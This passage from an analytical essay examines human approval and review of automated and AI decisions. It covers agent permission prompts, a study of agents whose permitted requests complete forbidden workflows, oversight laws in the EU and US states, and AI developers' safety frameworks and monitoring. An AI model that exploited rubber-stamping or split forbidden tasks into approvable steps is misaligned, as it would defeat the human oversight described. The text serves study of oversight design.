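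They summarise this trade-off by saying that clearer responsibility means less explainability, and vice versa. This is confusing, because they also argue that both decline as the exchanges multiply. They seem to use "explainability" in two senses. In an involved interaction, the caseworker sees more of the software's intermediate steps, so the software becomes easier for her to understand, but her own part in the result becomes harder to explain afterwards. On this reading, giving a reviewer more insight and influence makes it harder to isolate her contribution.

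The mathematics does not show that the tension is unavoidable. It shows that more questions create more possible paths, which makes the outcome harder for an observer to predict. Chiodo and colleagues then equate predicting what will happen with explaining what has happened. But nobody can predict a whole chess game, and a record of the moves often makes it possible to explain why one player lost. A good log could also make it possible to explain some stop orders, though not all.

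The formal model also ignores human limits, as they point out. It treats 20 yes-or-no questions as roughly equivalent to a single choice from a list of all 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers, although no caseworker could use such a list.

The law can divide liability for a harm even when nobody can separate each party's contribution. Chiodo and colleagues cite British cases about workers who had breathed asbestos dust under several employers and later developed cancer. Doctors could not identify which employer's fibres had caused it. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament soon changed the rule for this cancer so that a victim could recover full damages from any one of the employers. A similar approach could make the agency and its supplier pay for a wrongful stop without proof of whose error came first.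 Chiodo and colleagues would hold an individual reviewer solely liable only for malice or serious negligence.

### Getting approvers to judge

One remedy for rubber-stamping is to require approval less often and only for more serious decisions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this policy for the company's coding agent, which can perform low-risk actions freely within set boundaries but has to stop for review before riskier ones. Huang and Zhou, whose approval gate sorts actions by reversibility and impact, point out that overly coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones take a lot of work to maintain.

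Some evidence suggests that people judge better when asked less often. Anthropic's testers refused the planted command more often early in a session. Users of its coding agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may be paying more attention to plans, but rejecting a plan can also be a way of asking for changes. Even the testers who had seen few requests approved the dangerous command about five times out of six. In Yan's study, people with their own rules received fewer requests than those who decided on everything, yet approved a larger share of the overreaching ones. The two groups saw different mixes of requests, so this does not show that fewer requests made people less careful, but it does suggest that reducing the number is not enough.

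Another approach is to show people what an approval would lead to. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices, and the agent later asks to send the auditor "report.csv". The request looks harmless unless the user knows the agent built the file from the full invoice records several steps earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four ways of presenting such requests. They assigned 20 volunteers to each, and every volunteer made 12 decisions, half on requests that broke the user's instructions.

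When shown a short description of the next action, people approved 55.0 per cent of the forbidden requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3 per cent, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5 per cent. People approved 24.2 per cent with the last version, which contained the same facts as the log but put the combined effect in a single statement, linked to the steps behind it.

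Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The adjusted difference between the log and the combined statement was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the statement may have added nothing. The median decision also took longer, at 33.2 seconds with the combined statement compared with 16.3 with the short description, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent.

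This is still the most direct test of a remedy for uninformed approval, and with the remedy, people approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden requests. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. Half the requests their volunteers saw were forbidden, whereas a real user might see one in a thousand and be less alert.

An agency could also make the caseworker record her own view before she sees the software's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion about food ingredients. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. The participants liked the most effective designs least, so caseworkers would probably complain. The task had correct answers, and it remains uncertain whether the method helps people judge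 whether an action should happen at all.

Requiring written reasons might have a similar effect, because someone who expects to defend a decision has a motive to examine it. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka et al., 2000) found that people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But requiring someone to write a reason does not by itself hold her accountable. A busy caseworker can paste "income above limit" into every file, and an AI system can now draft a new, plausible reason for each one. Written reasons still help the claimant by giving her something specific to dispute.

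Planting wrongful stops among the files can show whether any of this works, and even a handful can reveal that a caseworker is approving everything. If she normally catches 70 per cent of wrongful stops and her errors are independent, the chance that she misses five in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. Someone who approves every file will miss all five, as will someone who catches wrongful stops only as often as Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command, nearly half the time.

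The test also changes who is responsible. Before it, managers can say they believed the caseworker was reading the files. If she misses all five planted stops and managers still rely on her signature, they share responsibility when the next claimant wrongly loses her payments.

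## Laws that require a human judgement

Most laws on human involvement specify when a person must judge, what powers she needs and what she has to look at. Legislatures write these rules before they know who the reviewers will be, so they cannot test whether a reviewer reads her files, as an institution can by planting wrongful cases. As of late 2026, the main rules give human judgement quite different roles.

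| Rule | What it covers | Role of human judgement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Precondition, with exceptions | 2018 |
| SB 947 (California) | Discipline and dismissal | Precondition if the employer relies mainly on software | July 2027 |
| HB 2175 (Arizona) | Denials of medical claims | Precondition | July 2026 |
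| AI Act, Article 14(5) (EU) | Acting on a remote biometric match | Precondition, with two people | December 2027 |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Loans, jobs, housing, benefits and similar matters | Auxiliary, on request after the decision | January 2027 |
| AI Act, rest of Article 14 (EU) | High-risk AI systems | Power to intervene | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Directive 3000.09 (US) | Autonomous weapons | Not fixed | 2012, reissued 2023 |

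Even a strict legal precondition is weaker than software that blocks a decision until a person has reviewed it. If a law forbids employers to dismiss people without human review, a payroll system can still remove someone whose case nobody reviewed. She stays dismissed until she, a regulator or a court acts. The penalties and who can enforce the rule therefore matter almost as much as its wording.

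### Decisions by software alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even when nobody invokes the right, so decisions with such effects normally require a person's judgement.

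The exceptions allow software to decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision, so human judgement has an auxiliary role.

The benefits agency would probably need a national law to use its Friday deadline for objections. If the caseworker is off with flu and payments stop for everyone on her list, software alone has made those decisions. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless a law authorises them, even if the caseworker had a formal right to object.

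In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on one way of avoiding the article. A lender had refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-reference agency, scored them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low.

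The Court wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the lender's step counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then have made no decision, and the lender could not have explained how SCHUFA calculated the score. A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer signs off on the loan decision. The Court did not specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. The ruling also does not guarantee applicants a human judgement, because SCHUFA could still rely on an exception. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid one.

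### A dismissal in California

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", became law on 30 September 2026. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), it covers systems based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human decisions. When an employer disciplines or dismisses an employee, its duties depend on how much it relies on the system's output.

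| How far the employer relies on the output | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Solely | The employer may not decide this way |
| Primarily | A human must corroborate the decision, and the employee must receive a notice |
| Less than primarily | Neither corroboration nor a notice |

Suppose a warehouse uses software that scores packers by the number of parcels they pack each hour. In August 2027, the software gives one packer a very low score and recommends dismissing her. Her manager has no other complaint, so the employer would be relying primarily on the software. Someone therefore has to corroborate the decision before the employer can use the score to dismiss her.

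A personnel officer can corroborate the score with the data behind it or other evidence, such as supervisors' evaluations, the packer's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the officer finds that the scanner at the packer's station was broken for three days, the score is inaccurate and the employer may not use it. If the scanner worked and the supervisors' evaluations also describe slow work, the employer may go ahead. It must then give the packer a separate written notice that it relied primarily on the software and that a human corroborated the output. The notice must also name a contact and state her right to a description of the data used.

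The Act prohibits the employer from using a score that nobody has reviewed. It does not prohibit the dismissal itself, so the manager could still dismiss the packer for a different reason that he can support.

The Act is vague about what the officer has to judge. One paragraph requires a human to corroborate "the decision", while the next covers whether the employer can corroborate "the ADS output" (the output of the automated decision system). Suppose the packer was slow because she spent the month training new staff. An officer who checks only the parcel logs will find that they match the score. If the officer has to corroborate only the output, she may stop there, but corroborating the decision should mean asking whether the packer deserves to lose her job. An officer who learned about the training could reject the score as misleading, but the Act does not require the officer to talk to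 anyone.

The Act also does not require the officer to have any training, independence or authority over the manager. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California’s “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026), advises employers that rubber-stamping will not satisfy the Act. That is a sensible reading of "corroborate", though a court would have to work out most of the detail.

An employer's easiest way round the Act is to claim that it did not rely "primarily" on the software, a term the Act leaves undefined. The Act limits this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on it or that it complied. (The clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits termination, probably because of a drafting slip. Crowell & Moring read it as covering termination too.)

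The packer may never get that far, because the employer has to notify her only if it relied primarily on the software. If the employer decides that it didn't, it sends no notice, and she may never find out that software scored her. An earlier version of the bill required a notice whenever a system assisted in the decision, so she would have received one.

The legislature also narrowed the bill in other ways. Earlier versions covered "workers" and the deactivation of their accounts, but the Act protects only employees, which leaves out drivers and couriers who work as contractors. A California Legislature analysis of one version describes a ban on using customer ratings as the only or primary input, whereas the final Act lists online customer reviews among the evidence that may corroborate a decision. A California State Assembly analysis of another bill, apparently the broader one that the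 governor vetoed in 2025, describes a right to appeal and a ban on relying even primarily on software, neither of which is in SB 947.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which may be less than the cost of a careful investigation with interviews. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the Act and seek court orders and punitive damages. Employees have no direct right to sue under it, although the National Law Review predicts that some will try to sue through a separate California law that lets employees pursue penalties for labour violations. A union can waive the Act in a collective agreement that protects its members from algorithmic management.

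### A doctor's judgement and a second pair of eyes

Arizona's House Bill 2175 requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review each decision to deny a claim, or to refuse to authorise treatment in advance, on the grounds that the treatment is medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Software can still approve claims by itself.

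This asymmetry makes sense for patients because they can lose their treatment through a wrongful denial, while a wrongful approval harms them little. But blocking a denial does not get an operation paid for, so patients also need a deadline by which the insurer must answer, in case the director does not read their request.

A director could get round the rule by quickly opening each file, agreeing with the software and closing it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 denials, an account that Cigna disputed. The phrase "independent medical judgement" gives a regulator grounds to challenge such a practice, but someone has to obtain the records first.

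The EU's AI Act has a stricter requirement for remote biometric identification, such as matching the faces of people in a crowd against a police database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match, for example by stopping the person identified, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The requirement to check "separately" should discourage the second officer from copying the first, but both will usually see the same photographs and may know that the software has already declared a match. EU or national legislators can also remove the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider two checks disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the protection depends heavily on how often legislators use this exception.

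### A loan refusal in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* provides for human review after a decision is made. It applies when an automated output "materially influences" a decision about a loan, a job, housing or another listed matter. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or recommending what to do. Anyone who suffers an adverse outcome can request "meaningful human review", which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

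The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must be trained, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and understand the system's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind the output. She also must not "default to the system output", which is an unusually direct attempt to forbid automation bias by law.

Suppose a woman in Denver asks a bank for a $6,000 loan to replace her car. The bank's software gives her a low score, and a loan officer refuses the application on 1 March 2027. By 31 March, the bank must explain the decision and the software's part in it in plain language, and tell her how to correct her data and ask for a review. It can include this information in the notice that federal law already requires lenders to send.

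On 5 April she asks for a review and explains that her income looks low because she spent four months on medical leave. The state was still writing the rules for such reviews in the autumn of 2026. Under the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the bank would have until 15 April to confirm receipt of her request and until 20 May to answer it. Where feasible, the reviewer would be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The reviewer could not use automated decision-making technology to help with the review.

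The reviewer would have to work out what kind of review could change the result. If the software had malfunctioned, she might have it corrected and run again. If it had lacked important information or the case was unusual, as here, she would probably have to consider the applicant's evidence about the leave. The reviewer's answer would have to give reasons that address that evidence specifically.

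The woman would get a much less thorough review if she wrote only that she disagreed. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was too low, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. Such a review is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement to consider primary evidence. It also makes the quality of the review depend on what the applicant thinks to send.

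The bank could also argue that a review is not commercially reasonable, but it would have to prove this with specific evidence. Under the draft, the answer would depend on the harm, whether it can be reversed, the value of further evidence, the cost of the review, the bank's size and the availability of qualified reviewers. This resembles the calculation for deciding when software should escalate a case, and it rightly includes the harm to the applicant.

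The draft would presume a review reasonable only if the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Losing a home counts as such a harm, but being refused a car loan probably would not. A small lender might therefore avoid reviewing its refusal of the woman's $6,000 loan, while her landlord could not avoid reviewing a decision that made her lose her home.

If nobody reviews the refusal, it stands. The draft would soften this default by requiring companies to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". That could keep a tenant in her flat or a claimant on benefits, but suspending a loan refusal would not give the applicant the loan.

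She also cannot sue the bank under the Act. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the right to a review, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Enforcement may not begin when the law takes effect. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), a federal court order of 27 April 2026 bars the Attorney General from acting on violations that occur before the court rules on a request to block the law temporarily, or within 14 days after that ruling. The company challenging the law has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to make the request. If the court has not ruled by May 2027, the bank could ignore the woman's letter without risking a penalty from the Attorney General.

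The draft may also have changed. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a deadline of 23 September for a revised version and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October, with final rules due before January. The law firm Duane Morris warned employers that the provisions on human review, among others, could change before taking effect.

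### A power to intervene

The rest of Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults and stay aware of automation bias. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. None of this requires a person to approve outputs or review them later.

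Depending on when she can act, this gives her a veto or an emergency stop. The article does not require her approval before an output takes effect, so if she does nothing, the system carries on. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That addresses some of the problems Poland's client advisers had, though it does not set a maximum caseload.

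The Act classes systems that decide who qualifies for public benefits as high-risk, so Article 14 applies to the agency's Monday list. The list could satisfy Article 14 if the caseworker had the right training, information and powers, and still violate Article 22 of the GDPR if payments stopped for people whose files she had not opened. An agency that treats "human oversight" as a single requirement could easily miss the violation.

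Suppliers can sometimes avoid Article 14 by showing that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. This exemption excludes systems that profile individuals, so software that predicts which benefits claimants are likely to be overpaid would probably not qualify.

For now, a bigger gap is that the high-risk requirements do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the amended timetable, which Legal 500 summarises, moves them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The two-person check for biometric matches is also delayed until December 2027.

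### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify which role that judgement must play. Depending on the weapon and the situation, it could be appropriate for an operator to approve each shot, supervise the weapon with the power to stop it, or activate it in a chosen area and let it select targets there. The United States told other governments in 2018 that the phrase requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it.

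This flexibility is justified because requiring approval for each shot could leave a ship defenceless against a salvo of missiles, while giving someone a short time to object may be useless in a crowded city. But when a standard can fit any human role, outsiders have little basis for saying that someone has broken it.

The directive sets firmer requirements for institutions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them, which makes human judgement a precondition for a whole class of weapons. Certain supervised defensive systems are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive is also internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

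### Rules that keep the machine in second place

Courts have also limited what software may contribute to a decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence. The sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret.

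The court allowed judges to use the tool within limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely remain in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must also include a warning about the score's weaknesses, including that it describes groups of offenders and not the individual.

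Loomis lost because the court found that the sentencing judge had other reasons and would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a judge could get round the rule without meaning to, because seeing a "high risk" label may lead them to give more weight to other factors that point the same way, and then sincerely list those factors as independent reasons. Asking judges to record a provisional sentence before they see the score would guard against this better than a written warning.

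China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in December 2022 on the use of AI in courts. Under its "auxiliary" principle, AI may not decide cases in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. The AI's results are only for reference, the judge is responsible for the ruling, and users may stop using the AI at any time.

"Auxiliary" describes the machine here, as "advisory" usually does. The judge's decision is a precondition for any ruling. But the opinion provides no way to tell whether a judge has reached her own decision or adopted the software's draft. It relies mainly on her personal responsibility, which could make her a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a poor system that her court had bought.

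### How "solely" invites token reviewers

If a rule applies only when no human takes part in a decision, a company can cheaply avoid it by paying someone to click "confirm", so that the records show a human decision. The people affected can end up worse off than if the decision were openly automated. When a lender relies on the GDPR's contract exception to reject a loan applicant automatically, she can at least demand human intervention and contest the result. If a token reviewer signed the rejection, the lender can claim that Article 22 gave her no such rights.

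In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that companies could not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight had to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

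Other regulators use similar definitions. California's privacy rules, which are separate from SB 947, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, and existing users must comply by 1 January 2027. According to Legal 500, human review takes a system out of this category only if the reviewer understands and evaluates the output, considers relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". However, it permits most such decisions if people can get human intervention afterwards, so in Britain human judgement has largely moved from a precondition to an auxiliary role.

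In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these definitions in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. The drivers had to litigate for years to get this finding, which most people who lose a job or a loan could not do.

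The same dispute has begun in Colorado. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments* argues that the Act should not apply if a human reviews an output and exercises independent judgement, even if she frequently agrees with it. Frequent agreement alone proves little. But the Chamber also wants the test to be whether she has the practical ability and authority to override the output, not whether she routinely does so. A loan officer who could override the software but never opened a file might pass that test, and the applicant would then lose her right to a proper review after the refusal.

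The Act's wording goes against the Chamber's position, since it covers outputs that only recommend or rank. In one example from the draft rules, an employer uses software to recommend promotions and has two people review each recommendation. The employer must still tell an unsuccessful candidate about the software and her rights.

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objects that "non-de minimis factor" is a much lower threshold than California's "replace or substantially replace". It wants the law to presume that the Act does not apply to general-purpose AI tools when a human keeps full authority over the decision. Colorado's threshold will certainly cover some decisions that a person really made, and companies will spend money on notices for them. But a company gains little by adding a token reviewer, because the applicant keeps her right to ask for a review even if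 someone clicked "confirm" before the refusal. That makes Colorado's threshold better than "solely", although the review comes only after the harm has begun.

Regulators still need evidence of what reviewers do. The Colorado draft would require companies to keep records of the reviewer's identity and training, the evidence available to the reviewer, the times of the review and a written justification. Comparing a few hundred of these records would show whether a reviewer had confirmed forty refusals in ten minutes, or had given a woman on medical leave the same reasons as everyone else, which a single record might not reveal.

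## Institutional judgement: advice, veto and prior approval

Most laws on human review address who should check the software's results once it is in use. Earlier, someone at the benefits agency had to decide whether to buy the software, a decision Green wants agencies to justify in public. Before that, a company had to decide whether to build and sell it. A board, committee or regulator usually has some say in such decisions and can hold any of the four roles.

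Britain's Parliament has a veto over some of the detailed rules that ministers write, such as those on benefits, and a power of prior approval over others. Under the "negative procedure", rules stand unless either House rejects them, usually within 40 days. Under the "affirmative procedure", they need Parliament's approval. The House of Commons last rejected rules under the negative procedure in 1979 and under the affirmative procedure in 1978. Whether rules pass or fail by default makes little difference when the ministers who propose them also lead the majority that votes on them.

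### What a body adds to a judgement

Unlike a single caseworker, a board can keep reviewing when someone is ill, because it can send a substitute. It also keeps minutes, so later members can learn why it turned a supplier down. Between them, its members may know benefits law, statistics and what it is like to live on benefits. As with a vote among caseworkers, this helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. A caseworker who finds 400 files a week too many can only complain, but a board that controls funding can refuse to pay for the software until the agency hires more reviewers.

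A body also creates problems. The people who want the software may appoint its members, and members who hope for another term then have a reason to agree with them. This is one route to capture, in which a body comes to serve those it is supposed to check. A board that meets once a month is also silent on most days, so it matters a great deal whether its silence counts as approval or refusal. If a decision goes wrong, each member can blame the others' votes and the managers can blame the board, so the claimant may find that no particular person has to answer to her.

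### Axon's ethics board

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The next year, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon followed the advice. In spring 2022, the board voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would use a drone armed with a Taser.

On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Within days, Axon paused the project and nine members, most of the board, resigned.

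The board was advisory, so its vote against a small police trial could not stop Axon from announcing a much broader plan. Members could still damage Axon's reputation by resigning, but the announcement had also drawn wide public criticism, so it is hard to tell how much the resignations contributed to the pause. Each member can resign only once, and the company then has fewer critics to consult about later plans.

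A binding vote would have given the members an alternative to leaving. But Axon might never have set up a board with that power, and the decision on face recognition shows that advice can work as long as a company values its advisers' approval.

### Experiments on people

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it can begin. Congress passed the law behind this system in 1974, two years after journalists exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

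The committee can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. University officials may forbid a study that the committee has approved, but they may not allow one without the committee's approval. A study therefore cannot proceed if the committee refuses it or makes no decision, and even the head of the university cannot waive this rule.

The delays and staff work involved in prior approval are fairly well documented. In a 2006 article in *Health Services Research*, the physician Lee Green and colleagues described seeking approval for the same low-risk study at 43 clinics for US veterans. One clinic's committee exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 gave it a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and the process took about 4,680 hours of staff time. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application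 back at least once, mostly over the wording of consent forms. Only 12 per cent asked for any change to the study's procedures or substance.

That study was never dangerous, so it cannot show how many dangerous experiments such committees stop. Abbott and Grady reviewed the research on American committees in 2011 and found plenty on delay and inconsistency but very little on whether the committees protect participants. Prevented harm is hard to count because researchers may not propose experiments they expect a committee to reject. The case for prior approval here rests mainly on what some researchers did before it existed.

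### Medicines

After a near miss with thalidomide, the United States replaced the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) veto over new drugs with a requirement for prior approval. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already used in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. She did this repeatedly, despite pressure from the company, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961.

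Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had handed out the drug for trials. The veto worked because Kelsey had time to read the file and was stubborn enough to keep objecting. If she had been away for 60 days with nobody covering for her, the company could have begun selling the drug. In 1962 Congress barred the sale of new drugs until the FDA approved them, and required manufacturers to show that their drugs worked.

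Patients also suffer when a good drug arrives late. Since 1992, manufacturers have paid fees that fund more reviewers, and the FDA has had target dates for its reviews. In a 2008 study, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that, even on extreme assumptions, patients lost no more than 56,000 years of life to drugs that were approved in this period and later withdrawn. These estimates come from a model, but they suggest that people had been dying because of the slower reviews.

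The fees reduced the delay, but silence from the FDA still meant that a drug could not be sold. In the benefits agency model, this is like raising *r*, the share of cases the reviewer answers in time, which helps as long as she doesn't become careless. There is some evidence that rushing reviews did harm. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a target date later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed the analysis.

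The FDA can overrule its own outside advisers. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although none of the 11 advisers who voted had agreed to treat the more favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Three members of the advisory committee then resigned, as Axon's advisers would a year later.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Companies that develop the most capable AI models have written rules for themselves that combine several of these roles. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity. If a model has "Critical" capability, meaning it could create a new kind of threat, safeguards are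 also required during development.

| Body | What it can do | If it objects or does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff | Assess the model and its safeguards, and recommend what to do | The leadership can decide anyway |
| Leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates) | Make the final decision and accept any remaining risk | There is no release |
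| Board of directors and its Safety and Security Committee | Review the decision; the board may reverse it | If the board objects, it can reverse the decision; if it does not answer, the decision stands |

The advisory group gives advice, the leadership must give prior approval, and the board has something between a veto and a power to reverse decisions. The framework states that the advisory group cannot "filibuster", that is, hold up a release by declining to take part.

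The board committee has had some independence since 2024, when OpenAI turned it into an oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee at that time, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Peters reports in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that the committee can delay a launch over safety concerns. But the company's leaders brief it on their own safety evaluations, so it relies for notice and information on the people whose decision it may want to stop.

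### One release, step by step

The 2026 release of OpenAI's model Astra shows how these powers fit together. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. Under the framework, such test results go to the advisory group, which can recommend treating the threshold as crossed. OpenAI paused work on Astra.

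The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. By then, OpenAI had introduced monitoring that checks every token, or fragment of text, that the model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing.

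OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and AFP reported that the release began two days later. For a release, the advisory group has to assess a report on the safeguards. It can recommend going ahead, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose alternatives. The leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. A reversal after release could cut off access to the model, but it could not undo an attack already carried out with the model's help.

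OpenAI announced both findings as the company's own ("we now believe"), which doesn't show whether the advisers and the leadership agreed. The company was working out the standard for Critical safeguards while a model that had to meet it was waiting for release. That gave everyone involved an incentive to settle on a standard the model could pass, even if they resisted that incentive.

The leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, for one-year terms, and has the final say on changes to the framework. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards do not say how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which does the assessments,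 in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

The leadership does not always say yes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it moves to outside users. The advisory group's part in this still sounds optional, since determinations "may be reviewed" with it.

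OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, commits the company not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Under California's law, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The state can therefore enforce this commitment, but OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

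### How developers' commitments moved in 2026

Three announcements in 2026 changed what developers promise to do before they build or release a model.

| Commitment | Does silence or a missing safeguard stop the action? | Does disagreement stop it? | Who can waive or change it? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised policy (February) | Not automatically | Outside reviewers can criticise; Anthropic decides | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic |
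| OpenAI's statement on safety cases (28 September) | Missing documentation should stop a training run | Only if someone has the power to reject the document | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| White House accord (29 September) | No | An auditor's criticism goes to a board committee | Each company | Nobody, in law |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to make adequate safeguards a precondition for further training, regardless of who wanted to continue. The original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to meet its own safety requirements.

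Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic also added Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals. It promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

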